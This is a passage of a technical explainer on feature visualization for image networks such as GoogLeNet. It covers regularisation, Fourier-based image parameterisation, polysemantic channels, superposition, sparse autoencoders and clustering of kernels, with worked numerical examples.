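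The noise raises the channel's activation, so it isn't an error in the gradient. But such patterns rarely occur in photographs, so they are little help in understanding what the channel does in ordinary use.

### Penalties and blurring

The most direct remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. This penalty is called total variation, and *Feature Visualization* credits Mahendran and Vedaldi with introducing it to the field in 2015. One version adds up the squares of the differences, as in these three rows of five pixels:

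| Pattern | Pixels | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| Fine stripes | 4, 6, 4, 6, 4 | 16 |
| Sharp edge | 4, 4, 4, 6, 6 | 4 |
| Gradual change | 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 | 1 |

The computer subtracts a multiple of this sum from the activation and maximises the result. Fine stripes receive the largest penalty, so they remain only if they greatly raise the activation. But the penalty is four times as large for the sharp edge as for the gradual change, so it also discourages edges that the channel may respond to.

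Blurring has a similar effect. After each step, the computer mixes the image with a blurred copy of itself:

x ← (1 − k) × x + k × blur(x)

Here k is the share of the blurred copy. Suppose k is 1 and the blur replaces each pixel in a row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. Stripes that alternate from pixel to pixel then vanish in one step, because the neighbours' contributions cancel the pixel's own. A wave that repeats every 32 pixels keeps 99% of its strength. The documentation for Lucent, a version of Lucid for the machine-learning library PyTorch, shows that the same blurring can be written as a penalty in the objective. The notebook on noise combines such a penalty with penalties for total variation and for departing from mid-grey.

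*Peeking inside Convnets* starts with a wide blur and gradually narrows it, so that large shapes form before details. This worked well on VGG-S, a network with five convolutional layers. The images showed collars and brass instruments, and about 50 of the 512 units were related to dogs. The images for GoogLeNet's mixed4c layer were more detailed but looked "psychedelic". The centre usually seemed to represent what the unit detects, while the edges filled with random detail.

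The post hypothesises that each layer discards details such as pose, and that a search back through many layers has to fill them in without coordination. The edges may have a simpler cause, which is that the post optimises a single position, and pixels far from the centre of its receptive field have little influence on it. Neither explanation has much to do with fine noise, so blurring alone would not be enough for a network as deep as GoogLeNet.

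In 2016, Tyka used a bilateral filter, which partly improves on blurring. It averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, so it preserves strong edges. *SALVE* (2025) still uses penalties on total variation and large pixel values, combined with random transformations, to visualise features found by a sparse autoencoder.

### Random transformations

Another remedy is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each optimisation step. This favours patterns that still activate the channel after small changes. Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced the random shift, known as jitter, in 2015.

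Jitter reduces fine patterns in two ways. First, shifting the finest stripes by one pixel swaps light and dark, so stripes that increase a unit's activation in one step decrease it about as much in another. The same shift hardly changes a wave that repeats every 32 pixels. Second, jitter evens out the gradient. In the row of seven pixels, the interior pixels alternate between being read once and twice, and a one-pixel shift swaps them. Averaged over both positions, each interior pixel is read 1.5 times, so the stripes in the gradient disappear.

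Transforming the image during optimisation lowers the activation it reaches. The Lucid tutorial optimises channel 476 of mixed4a for 512 steps under different settings. The objective reached 2,420 without transformations, 1,853 with jitter of up to 2 pixels, and 1,196 with a full set of shifts, scalings and rotations. The full set roughly halved the activation, but each figure comes from a single run and the full set also involves padding, so the comparison is only a rough guide. The image with the highest activation is therefore not the most informative one, and comparing methods by activation alone would favour noisy images.

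### Waves in place of pixels

The third remedy keeps the same objective but changes how the computer stores the image. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave it contains. The computer can optimise these amounts and convert them into pixels each time it runs the network. Before converting them, it divides each amount by the wave's frequency f. In photographs, fine waves are much weaker than coarse ones, roughly in proportion to 1/f, so with this scaling the stored numbers for a typical photograph would be similar in size at every frequency.

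The effect on the search follows from the chain rule. Let c be the stored number for a wave and b = c/f its actual strength in the image, and suppose that every wave's strength has the same gradient g. The gradient for the stored number is then g/f. In plain gradient ascent, c changes by ηg/f, and b therefore changes by

ηg/f²

The division by f applies twice, once in the gradient and once in the conversion to an image, so a wave of frequency 16 changes 1/256 as much as a wave of frequency 1.

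The published recipe uses Adam, which changes this ratio. Adam keeps a running average m of each number's gradient and a running average v of its square, and takes a step of about

η × m / √v

If the gradient stays steady and positive, m and √v are equal and the step is about η, whatever the gradient's size. Every stored number then changes by the same amount, and only the conversion divides by f, so the wave of frequency 16 changes about 1/16 as much as the wave of frequency 1. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is close to 0 and the stored number hardly changes. Random shifts often change the sign of a fine wave's gradient, which may be one reason transformations and the Fourier method work well together.

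Adam applied directly to pixels has nearly the opposite effect. It moves almost every pixel by about the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compared three ways of choosing the steepest direction and found that equal steps like these increase high frequencies, while steps in the Fourier representation reduce them.

Colours need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel in a photograph usually rise and fall together. Correlations measured in the training set are used to define three new numbers for each pixel. *Optimization Visualization* (ryanholbrook, 2021) adapts Lucid's code for a later version of the software library TensorFlow. In this adaptation, raising the first number by 1 raises red, green and blue by 0.56 to 0.58, so it controls brightness. Raising the second by 1 adds about 0.2 to red and takes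 about 0.2 from blue. Raising the third mainly lowers green. Equal steps in the first two numbers therefore change brightness about three times as much as the balance of red and blue, which suits photographs better than three independent colour values would.

An image's average brightness has a frequency of 0, which the code can't divide by, so it divides by the lowest nonzero frequency instead. After the colour conversion, the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), turns each value v into a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0 becomes mid-grey, and no pixel can go beyond black or full brightness.

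The idea grew out of earlier methods that modified the gradient. Øygard blurred it in 2015, and a year later Mordvintsev normalised its frequencies, which changed the images dramatically. Olah then recast the method as ordinary gradient ascent on an image stored differently, which is called preconditioning.

The Fourier method has since become standard. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced a stricter method called MACO, which fixes the strength of every wave so that only its position can change. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses the Fourier method as the baseline for MACO. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) kept the Fourier method for GoogLeNet because MACO gave slightly noisier images with less contrast when the search started from a photograph.

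### The recipe with its 2017 settings

The whole procedure for channel 11 of mixed4a is below. The number of steps, the learning rate and the transformations come from *Feature Visualization*, and the 1/f scaling and the sigmoid come from the code.

```
Start with small random numbers for the waves, in three colour components.

The optimisation repeats the same steps 2,560 times. It first divides each number by its wave's frequency and adds up the waves, then converts the colours to red, green and blue and applies the sigmoid. Next, it pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it at random by up to 16 pixels, scales it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05, and rotates it by a random whole number of degrees from -5 to 5. It shifts the image at random again, by up to 8 pixels, and crops the padding. It then runs GoogLeNet on the image and averages channel 11 of mixed4a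 over all positions. Finally, it backpropagates from this average to the numbers for the waves and updates them with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.05.

Repeat steps 1 and 2 once more and save the image.
```

The transformations apply only to the copy that goes through the network, so the saved image stays upright and at its original size. The padding keeps the edges of the image from causing artefacts. The first shift is up to 16 pixels, the distance between neighbouring positions in mixed4a. The longest of the four stride patterns also repeats every 16 pixels, so this shift can even out all four. Rotation mostly affects the outer parts of the image, since turning it by five degrees moves a pixel at the middle of one side by about 10 pixels but leaves the centre in place.

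The image's low-frequency components change fastest, so broad areas of light and colour form in the noise before finer texture does. By the end, the pattern for channel 11 repeats across the whole image. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* notes that the layout changes from run to run even with the same objective, so a run from different noise would arrange the pattern differently.

### Faster search or hidden regulariser

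Total variation changes the objective, so it changes which image is best. The Fourier method keeps the same objective, and its stored waves can represent the same images as pixels can, so the local maxima are the same images as before. It does change the path the search takes from the starting noise, which affects how quickly the search moves and which maximum it reaches. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* lists easier optimisation and this choice between maxima as two separate reasons why the way an image is stored can matter.

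Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the Fourier method produces better images only because it works faster than ordinary gradient ascent, or because it leads to different images. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it had not finished and might eventually reach images just as good. But when they switched off all the other regularisers, the Fourier method still seemed to reduce fine patterns, which suggests that it leads to different images. They add that a fair comparison is difficult because each method needs its own settings.

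In the Lucid tutorial, an image optimised for channel 2 of mixed4a reached an activation of 809 after 512 steps on pixels, and 1,191 after the same number of steps on decorrelated colours and waves. The second search was clearly faster in this one run, but the run doesn't show what activation either would eventually have reached.

The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, because if a search stops before the fine waves have fully developed, slowing them down has much the same effect as penalising them. The difference would matter more in a search ten times as long, which might not improve the picture because fine patterns that the gradient consistently reinforces can still build up.

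### What optimisation adds to photographs

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert prefer optimised images to dataset examples mainly because optimised images separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely correlates with its activation. *Peeking inside Convnets* has a good example from VGG-S. The photographs that most activated one unit were of dogs, but the optimised image showed mainly the pattern on the muzzle.

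Optimising an image sometimes shows that a feature that often appears with an object also raises the network's score for that object. Mordvintsev and colleagues optimised images for the class "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Arms probably appeared in many of the training photographs. Adding arms raised the score, so the network had not learned to tell the dumbbell apart from the person lifting it.

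In other cases, photographs show more clearly what a unit responds to. Some optimised images in *Peeking inside Convnets* were hard to interpret without the photographs that activated the same units, which showed grids in one case and out-of-focus backgrounds in another. An optimised image can also differ so much from any photograph that it reveals little about the unit's ordinary behaviour. The documentation for Lucent raises this concern and calls such images a kind of "super-stimulus".

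The choice of regulariser involves a similar trade-off. With weak regularisation, nearly everything in the image comes from the network, but the image may not resemble anything real. Stronger regularisation gives more natural images. At the extreme, a generator trained on photographs can make them look almost real, but it is then unclear which details come from the network and which from the generator. The 2017 recipe's regularisation is fairly weak, since it favours smooth and robust patterns but uses no information about what objects look like.

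Optimisation is also more flexible than searching through photographs. Researchers can use it to see how an image would have to change to activate a second channel as well, or repeat it at different stages of training. However, it normally produces only one strongly activating image at a time, which may show only part of what a channel responds to. The 2017 article therefore also adds a term to the objective that makes several images differ from each other.

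### Software

Google researchers announced Lucid in March 2018 together with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Lucid is now difficult to run. Its README warns that it does not support TensorFlow 2, and the open-source software index ecosyste.ms lists its repository as archived, with the last change in February 2023.

Lim Swee Kiat adapted Lucid for PyTorch as Lucent, which Tom Lieberum developed further and documented. According to the documentation, Lucent is under active development, but the latest release listed on piwheels' *torch-lucent* page is from May 2021. The maintainer of a Lucent fork, a separate copy of the code, says that the original seems abandoned and no longer works with the default libraries in Colab, Google's online programming environment. Running Lucent there therefore requires older versions of those libraries or a repaired copy of Lucent. The recipe is also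 short enough to write from scratch. ryanholbrook's adaptation is a few hundred lines long, and most of those lines handle the transformations and plotting.

Lucent's default settings differ from the published ones. It runs 512 steps instead of 2,560, pads the image by 12 pixels, shifts it by up to 8 pixels and then up to 4, scales it by 0.9 to 1.1 and rotates it by up to 10 degrees. Anyone who wants to reproduce the 2017 images has to set the published values by hand.

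The choice of network matters even more. Lucent's quickstart loads a version of InceptionV1 with the layer names used in Distill, while the longer tutorial loads the GoogLeNet that comes with torchvision, PyTorch's image library. Torchvision's weights come from a different training run, so channel 11 of its "inception4a" has no particular connection to channel 11 of "mixed4a" in the quickstart's network. The tutorial's example channel first gave a plain grey image without transformations, and the optimisation worked only when it started from stronger random noise.

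## A channel that responds to cats, foxes and cars

A single optimised image shows only part of what unit 55 of mixed4e, a channel in the seventh inception module, responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised several images for it together, with an extra term in the objective that made the images differ, and got cats, foxes and cars. In 2020 Olah and colleagues described the channel as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They don't think it responds to a subtle property that cats and cars share, because the optimised images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

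A channel that responds to cats, foxes and cars is called polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Unit 9 of mixed5a also gives images that look quite different from one another, but they all show balls. "Multifaceted" is a broader term for any channel that responds to several distinct cases, related or not. A person has to decide whether the cases are related, by judging that a golf ball and a football are the same sort of thing and that a fox and a car are not.

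Channels with several meanings make a network's weights hard to interpret. If a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the connection between them represents 25 possible relations, and nobody can examine them individually.

### Why one image can mislead

Suppose a channel responds to two patterns, and an image contains them in amounts a and b. Neither amount can be negative, and the constraint a² + b² = 1 keeps the total contrast fixed, much as Erhan and colleagues fixed the length of the image. The table gives the channel's response to three images under two rules.

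| Image | a | b | Larger of 3a and 2b | 3a + 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pattern only | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Second pattern only | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Blend | 0.83 | 0.55 | 2.50 | 3.61 |

If the response is the larger of 3a and 2b, the best image contains only the first pattern, so it doesn't show a viewer that the channel also responds to the second. A run can still end at the second pattern. If it starts where 2b is larger than 3a, a small increase in a doesn't change the response, so gradient ascent raises only b and the run stops at a response of 2. With starting points spread evenly over the allowed values, this would happen in about 37% of runs.

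If the response is 3a + 2b, the best image is a blend, with a = 3/√13 and b = 2/√13. It produces a stronger response than either pattern alone, even if no photograph contains both. Every starting point leads to the same blend, so repeating the search doesn't reveal the separate patterns.

Unit 55 is probably closer to the sum. If mixed4e stacks its branches in the order given earlier, its first 256 channels, including unit 55, come from the 1×1 branch. Before the ReLU, unit 55 is then a weighted sum of mixed4d's channels at one position, plus a constant, so the inputs for cats and cars add up. A whole image has more room for both than the toy example, since whiskers can appear in one corner and a bumper in another. The other rule is closer to a channel whose cases suppress each other. Olah and colleagues found separate channels for dog heads facing left and right that inhibit each other over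 three layers, before later channels respond to both.

### Several images for one channel

Erhan and colleagues found in 2009 that most random starts led to the same pattern, so random starts may miss a second kind of image that a channel responds to. One remedy is to choose the starting image. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune did this for a close relative of AlexNet. For the output unit "bell pepper", they took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that class and recorded the 4,096 activations that each produced in a late layer. They compressed each list of activations to 50 numbers and then to a point on a plane, using a method that places similar photographs close together, and grouped the points into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre and started an ordinary optimisation from that blurry average.

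The ten images included a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers still on the plant. For "movie theater", the method produced images of both the rows of seats inside and the façade. Two of the images for "grocery store" looked so much like rows of fruit that the network scored them higher as "custard apple" and "fig".

Nguyen and colleagues took the 1,000 images or patches that most activated a hidden unit, from a set of 50,000 validation images, and clustered them. The visualisations from different clusters hardly differed in the first two layers. They differed in rotation, pose and colour from the third layer on, and showed quite different things in still deeper layers.

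However, the user chose the number of images by asking the clustering for ten groups. The images' content also doesn't come entirely from the unit. An average of red peppers is already reddish, so some of the red in the final picture may be left over from this starting image.

Wei and colleagues had tried something similar in 2015. According to *Feature Visualization*, they clustered activations from the whole training set and optimised an image for each cluster's centre. Nguyen and colleagues instead describe the method as masking part of the backward pass, and add that it showed only two facets per output unit.

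The extra term that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used for unit 55 needs no photographs. They call it a diversity term and borrowed it from style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another. The program optimises several images at once and computes a table G, called a Gram matrix, for each. With A[i, j, z] for the activations, as before, the entry for channels y and z is

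G(y, z) = Σ A[i, j, y] × A[i, j, z], summed over all i and j

An entry is large when the two channels are active in the same places. The program then writes each table as one long list and compares the lists for every pair of images p and q:

C = − Σ (Gₚ · G_q) / (‖Gₚ‖ × ‖G_q‖), summed over all p and all q ≠ p

Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they have the same proportions. The search maximises C together with the channel's activation in all the images. A layer with two channels and three positions shows what counts as a difference:

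| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Entries of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 0, 1 |
| Q | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 1 |
| R | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 2 |

P and Q contain the same things in different places. Their tables are identical and their cosine is 1, so moving a pattern around does not lower the cosine. R has a different mixture, with both channels active at the first position, and its cosine with P is 4/√35, or about 0.68.

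The term helped even in fairly early layers. For unit 97 of mixed4a, it gave four different curvy patterns. For unit 143, the fur channel that also responded to a spoon, some of the new images had no eyes, which was the first sign that "top of a dog's head" was too narrow a description.

Because C rewards any difference in the layer's activations, whether or not it matters to the channel, the images can include irrelevant details such as eyes. The differences can also be unnatural. For example, the images for the ball channel don't separate footballs from golf balls and tennis balls as a person would. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think that clustering photographs divides the cases more naturally, but that it may be less useful for predicting what the network does with other data. They treat the diverse images as predictions to check against photographs. Reporting each image's activation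 would also be sensible, since a heavily weighted C could produce images that differ from one another but barely activate the channel.

### Channels and other directions

Because unit 55 responds to both cats and cars, a channel may not be the right thing to visualise. This is a harder problem than deciding how many pictures to draw.

At each position, mixed4e produces 832 activations, which together define a point in an 832-dimensional space. Each channel is one axis of this space, and a weighted combination of channels is a direction that need not follow any axis. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a channel for black and white to one for mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic.

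Studies comparing channels with random directions disagree somewhat. In 2013, the year before GoogLeNet, Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions seemed just as meaningful as single channels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found that people could interpret single channels more often than random directions. *Feature Visualization* cites both and says that, in its authors' experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than channels do. The article's pictures of random directions don't help settle the question, because the authors picked them by hand for being interpretable.

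A random direction may look meaningful simply because a late layer gives similar photographs similar activations, so the photographs that score highest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. A shared theme is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction. The advantage of single channels probably comes from the ReLU, which acts on each channel separately and so gives the axes a special role. But this advantage holds only on average, and in 2017 nobody had a good way to choose better directions.

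### Superposition

The best clue to why channels mix things is that the network separates cars from everything else and then mixes them back in. A channel in mixed4c responds to cars. Olah and colleagues expected the next layer to have a car channel too, but they found the car signal spread over several channels that mainly respond to dogs.

They call this superposition, and they think training favours it because it saves channels. A small example shows how it can work. Suppose a layer has two channels but the network has to represent three things. Each gets a direction, 120 degrees from the others (these are values before the ReLU, so they can be negative):

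```
dog    ( 1.00,  0.00)
car    (-0.50,  0.87)
ball   (-0.50, -0.87)
```

A photograph of a car gives the layer activations of (−0.50, 0.87). A later unit whose weights are the car direction gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. Units with the dog and ball directions as weights give −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. Two channels can therefore represent three things, provided they appear one at a time. With a dog and a car in the same place, the activations are (0.50, 0.87), and the dog and car units give only 0.5 each. With all three, the activations cancel to 0. This arrangement suits cars and dogs because they seldom appear in the same place in a photograph.

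The number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other grows exponentially with the number of channels, so large layers have room for far more of them. Two random directions in 832 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√832, or 0.035, so they interfere very little.

A polysemantic channel doesn't prove superposition, however. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives three other ways one can arise. In the simplest, a network has no more things to represent than channels, but the directions that represent them don't line up with the channel axes. If two things have the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the second channel responds to both, even though the directions are perpendicular. Rotating the axes would separate these two things, but no rotation can separate more things than there are channels.

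### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder looks for the separate directions using only a large collection of activations. Let x be the list of activations at one position. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes a strength for each of many learned directions:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions in those strengths to rebuild the original list:

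x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here the d's are the directions, the f's are their strengths, W is a table of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Training adjusts everything except x to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to 0, so that each x is a sum of only a few directions.

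In the two-channel example, the autoencoder could rebuild the car's activations from the car direction alone, at a strength of 1, with a penalty of λ. It could also use the directions (−1, 0) and (0, 1), at strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, with a penalty of 1.37λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so using the car direction gives the lower total loss because its penalty is smaller.

The penalty favours any direction along which activations often lie. If dogs and lawns had perpendicular directions of length 1 and always appeared together at equal strength, the penalty would be 2λ for two separate directions but only 1.41λ for a single dog-on-a-lawn direction. The penalty can therefore bring back the lawn behind the dog, which optimised images were supposed to remove.

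In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained such autoencoders on GoogLeNet's first five layers, with two to eight times as many directions as channels. Each was trained on 5 billion lists of activations, sampled from ten positions per photograph. Most positions fall on backgrounds and give small values, so Gorton sampled positions with large values more often.

The autoencoder divided some channels roughly as hoped. Unit 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary direction and one for fur. It also found directions for curves at angles that no single channel covers. Unit 359 of the same layer responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it into one direction for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a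 failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. The double-curve direction weakened and the two single-curve directions grew stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the number of features a channel seems to contain depends on λ, which the researcher chooses.

To visualise a learned direction d, a program maximises the dot product of d with the layer's activations and otherwise follows the same recipe. Maximising the strength f instead would often give zero gradients because of the ReLU. Gorton made these images with Lucent, after repairing a normalisation layer that Lucent's conversion had altered, changing the network's behaviour. Each image appears beside photographs from ten equal intervals between 0 and the direction's highest activation, because the top photographs alone can make a direction look more selective than it is.

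### Learned directions in the later layers

Nobody seems to have published a decomposition of unit 55, but *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) covers layers mixed4a to mixed4e, which include the unit's own. With the ordinary penalty, many directions often never become active. Bozoukov cites an autoencoder trained on a language model in which only 12 million of 34 million directions ever became active. His version drops the penalty, keeps the 32 largest strengths for each list of activations and sets the rest to 0. It has 16 times as many directions as channels, or 13,312 for mixed4e.

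Many of the directions the paper shows concern animals. In mixed4b, some respond to animals facing left or right, or to animals on one side of the picture. In mixed4d and mixed4e, they are more often specific to a species or a dog breed. The paper also traces a path through three layers. Directions for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed into one for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds into others for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. Each of these directions is easier to describe than the channel for "cats, foxes and cars", but the paper presents chosen examples and doesn't estimate how typical they are.

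The optimised images were less helpful here than in early layers, and a purer direction doesn't necessarily produce a clearer image. Bozoukov found the images for these layers very abstract and often needed photographs to make sense of them.

He also argues that animal directions concentrate in the channels of the 5×5 branches, and gives the example of a direction in mixed4c with about 40% of its length there. If that figure is a ratio of lengths, the example is weak evidence, because the branch supplies 64 of mixed4c's 512 channels and a direction spread evenly over the layer would reach √(64/512), or 35%. In mixed3b, Gorton found some directions with as much as 80% of their positive weights in the 5×5 branch and others with almost none. Many were spread over several branches, so an autoencoder trained on one branch, as Gorton's first ones for mixed3a and mixed3b were, will miss part of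 what the layer represents.

### Splitting a channel by its inputs

A sparse autoencoder replaces the channels with a new set of directions, while another approach keeps the polysemantic channel and divides its incoming weights. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, using the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Channel 1660 in that layer responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Its optimised image mixes cauliflower patterns with bits of clock, like the blend in the toy example.

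For each of the two classes, they calculated the average contribution of every channel in the preceding layer to channel 1660. The two lists of contributions had a cosine of 0.47. They count a channel as polysemantic if this number is below 0.5, since different inputs then drive it for different classes. This test is more definite than asking a person whether two things are related, but the two methods may disagree. For example, a channel that receives left-facing and right-facing dogs from separate inputs could count as polysemantic if the two belonged to different classes.

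They then replaced the channel with three. The first keeps the clock inputs and the shared inputs, the second keeps the cauliflower inputs and the shared inputs, and the third keeps only the shared inputs. Suppose a photograph of a clock gives 4 through the clock inputs, 0 through the cauliflower inputs and 1 through the shared inputs. The new channels give 5, 1 and 1. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 5, the same as the original channel. This works for every image, so the network's predictions don't change.

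Across all the polysemantic channels that Hesse and colleagues found in this layer, the new channel for the first class reached on average 114% of the original activation on images of its own class and −21% on images of the other. For the second new channel, the figures were 125% and −9%. The optimised images also separated the two classes, although a faint cauliflower pattern remained in the one for clocks, perhaps because of the shared inputs. The method needs class labels and separates only two things at a time, so they expect it to work best in late layers.

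Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, removed the need for labels. They take the image regions that activate a unit most and multiply each input by its weight to get its contribution. Then they cluster the lists of contributions with an algorithm that determines the number of clusters itself, unlike the one behind the ten bell peppers. They assign each input's weight to the cluster or clusters where that input clearly matters most, or split it equally among all the clusters if none stands out. In the clock example, the parts would give 4.5 and 0.5, which add up to 5 without a subtraction.

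They tested the method mainly on DINOv2, a vision transformer, which doesn't rely on convolutions. The table compares some of the results. Coherence measures how similar a unit's most activating images are in the model's representation, and accuracy is measured on ImageNet classification with the rebuilt activations.

| Method | Coherence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 84.3 |
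| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 77.6 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 84.3 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 82.9 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 84.3 |

On another measure, how well a one-concept description predicts a unit's activation over the whole test set, DUNE only slightly outscored the best autoencoder, 34.1 to 33.0. A panel of language models that judged the top images ranked an older factorisation method first and DUNE second. DUNE also produces duplicates, because it splits each unit separately and several units may contain the same thing. It currently handles only layers without spatial kernels, which would rule out GoogLeNet's 3×3 and 5×5 branches but not the 1×1 branch that unit 55 seems to belong to.

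### Whether the learned directions are real

The loss of accuracy in the table is one standard objection to sparse autoencoders, because the directions cannot account for whatever the reconstruction leaves out. Newer designs have reduced the loss to a point or two. The JumpReLU version has almost none, but its directions were less coherent than the original units on this test.

A second problem is that an autoencoder trained again from different random weights can find different directions, which weakens the claim that these directions are the network's own. The Archetypal autoencoder was designed to give more stable results. When Bağcı and colleagues matched the directions from repeated runs, its average similarity was 86.9%, against 91.7% for DUNE. Stability doesn't show that the directions are correct, since a method can make the same mistake every time.

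An interpretable direction may also reveal little about what a network has learned. As one difficulty with autoencoders, Hesse and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Heap and colleagues obtained interpretable results from transformers with random weights. The colour patches in untrained first-layer kernels raised a similar concern. A comparison with an untrained network would help in both cases.

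People also disagree about how to measure readability. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes a numerical score and recommends checking such scores against large experiments with people. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test from work on language models. A program captions the patches of five photographs that strongly activate a direction, and a language model uses the captions and activations to write a description of the direction. A language model then uses the description to predict the activations on five other strongly activating photographs and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

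Chiaburu and colleagues checked this score in a survey of human users and compared it with the usual measures, such as reconstruction error, the number of active directions and how nearly perpendicular the directions are. The usual measures correlated neither with the new score nor with one another. They conclude that no single measure of this kind can verify that a direction is interpretable. An autoencoder can have few active directions, nearly perpendicular to each other, that match no human concept. A good value on one of these measures is therefore poor evidence that learned directions are interpretable, though the result doesn't show that they are uninterpretable. The new score depends on captions, so it may miss patterns that are hard to put into words, such as those found by the high-low frequency detectors.

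The more promising reply to these objections is to change a direction's strength and see what happens. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) makes this the main argument for using autoencoders on vision models. Bağcı and colleagues applied the same kind of test to a captioning model, suppressing the parts linked to an object such as a cake and checking whether the caption dropped the cake and kept everything else. Suppressing DUNE's parts damaged the rest of the caption less than using the four autoencoders they compared, but the autoencoders' directions could also be used to remove objects.

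*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses an intervention to generate the description. The program feeds a blank white image to a vision encoder connected to a language model, activates one learned direction inside the encoder, and prompts the language model to describe the image. A blank image has no background objects to confuse the description, but the description also depends on how the language model interprets an internal state that real images may never produce.

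## Clusters of kernels, each shown by a few representatives

From mixed3a to mixed5b, GoogLeNet has 5,488 channels. At ten seconds each, looking at one image per channel would take about fifteen hours. Many channels are variations on one another, so a shorter display could put similar kernels together and show only a few from each group. The procedure has six steps:

1. Describe each kernel by a list of numbers, such as its weights or its channel's activations on a set of photographs.
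2. Calculate how similar each pair of lists is.
3. Let an algorithm sort the kernels into clusters.
4. Choose one or more representatives of each cluster.
5. Make a picture of each representative, by printing the kernel in the first layer or by optimising an image in deeper ones.
6. Look for what the pictures in a cluster have in common.

*Functionality-Oriented Convolutional Filter Pruning* (2018) applies most of these steps to VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers. It optimises an image for each channel, starting from random noise, and uses these images to measure how similar the channels are to one another. The algorithm sorts each layer's channels into 14 to 61 clusters, and the paper shows the channels by their optimised images. The purpose is to shrink the network by removing some channels, since those that do the same job can ideally replace one another.

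Comparing optimised images has a drawback, because their layout changes from run to run. Suppose three rows of four pixels each contain one bright spot:

```
image 1   1  0  0  0
image 2   0  1  0  0
image 3   0  0  0  1
```

Each pair of images differs in two pixels, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison makes all three pairs equally different. The earth mover's distance instead treats brightness as piles of pebbles and finds the least total distance the pebbles must travel to turn one image into the other. Image 1 is then at distance 1 from image 2 and 3 from image 3. *Deep learning systems as complex networks* (2018) used this distance to cluster greyscale pictures of what a network's units respond to, and plotted a sample from each cluster as a check.

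The clusters also depend on the clustering rule. Suppose kernels A and B have a similarity of 0.9, B and C have 0.8, and A and C have 0.6, and the algorithm merges groups whose similarity is at least 0.75. It merges A and B first. Single linkage uses the closest pair, so C joins them because its similarity to B is 0.8. Average linkage uses C's mean similarity to A and B, which is (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.7, so C stays out. The three kernels therefore form one cluster or two depending on the rule, which the finished display doesn't show.

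### First-layer clusters printed in full

Such a display is easiest to judge in the first layer, because the kernels there are readable. *Convergent Learning* (2015) clustered the units of two separately trained networks together, using the correlations between their activations. For the first layer, it showed each cluster separately, with the kernels grouped by network.

Cluster 6 contains edges at 135 degrees from both networks. Clusters 10 and 12 contain edges at 45 degrees, and clusters 1, 3 and 4 contain blobs of colour. Cluster 3 has seven kernels, four from one network and three from the other. A kernel type that appears in both networks can't be an accident of a single training run, so these clusters are more convincing than clusters from one network would be.

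All the kernels in each cluster are shown here, so a reader can check each label against the whole cluster. The labels are coarse, since two clusters are both labelled as 45-degree edges. The algorithm may have separated these two by stripe width or colour, or it may have made more clusters than necessary.

### Weights, activations and effects

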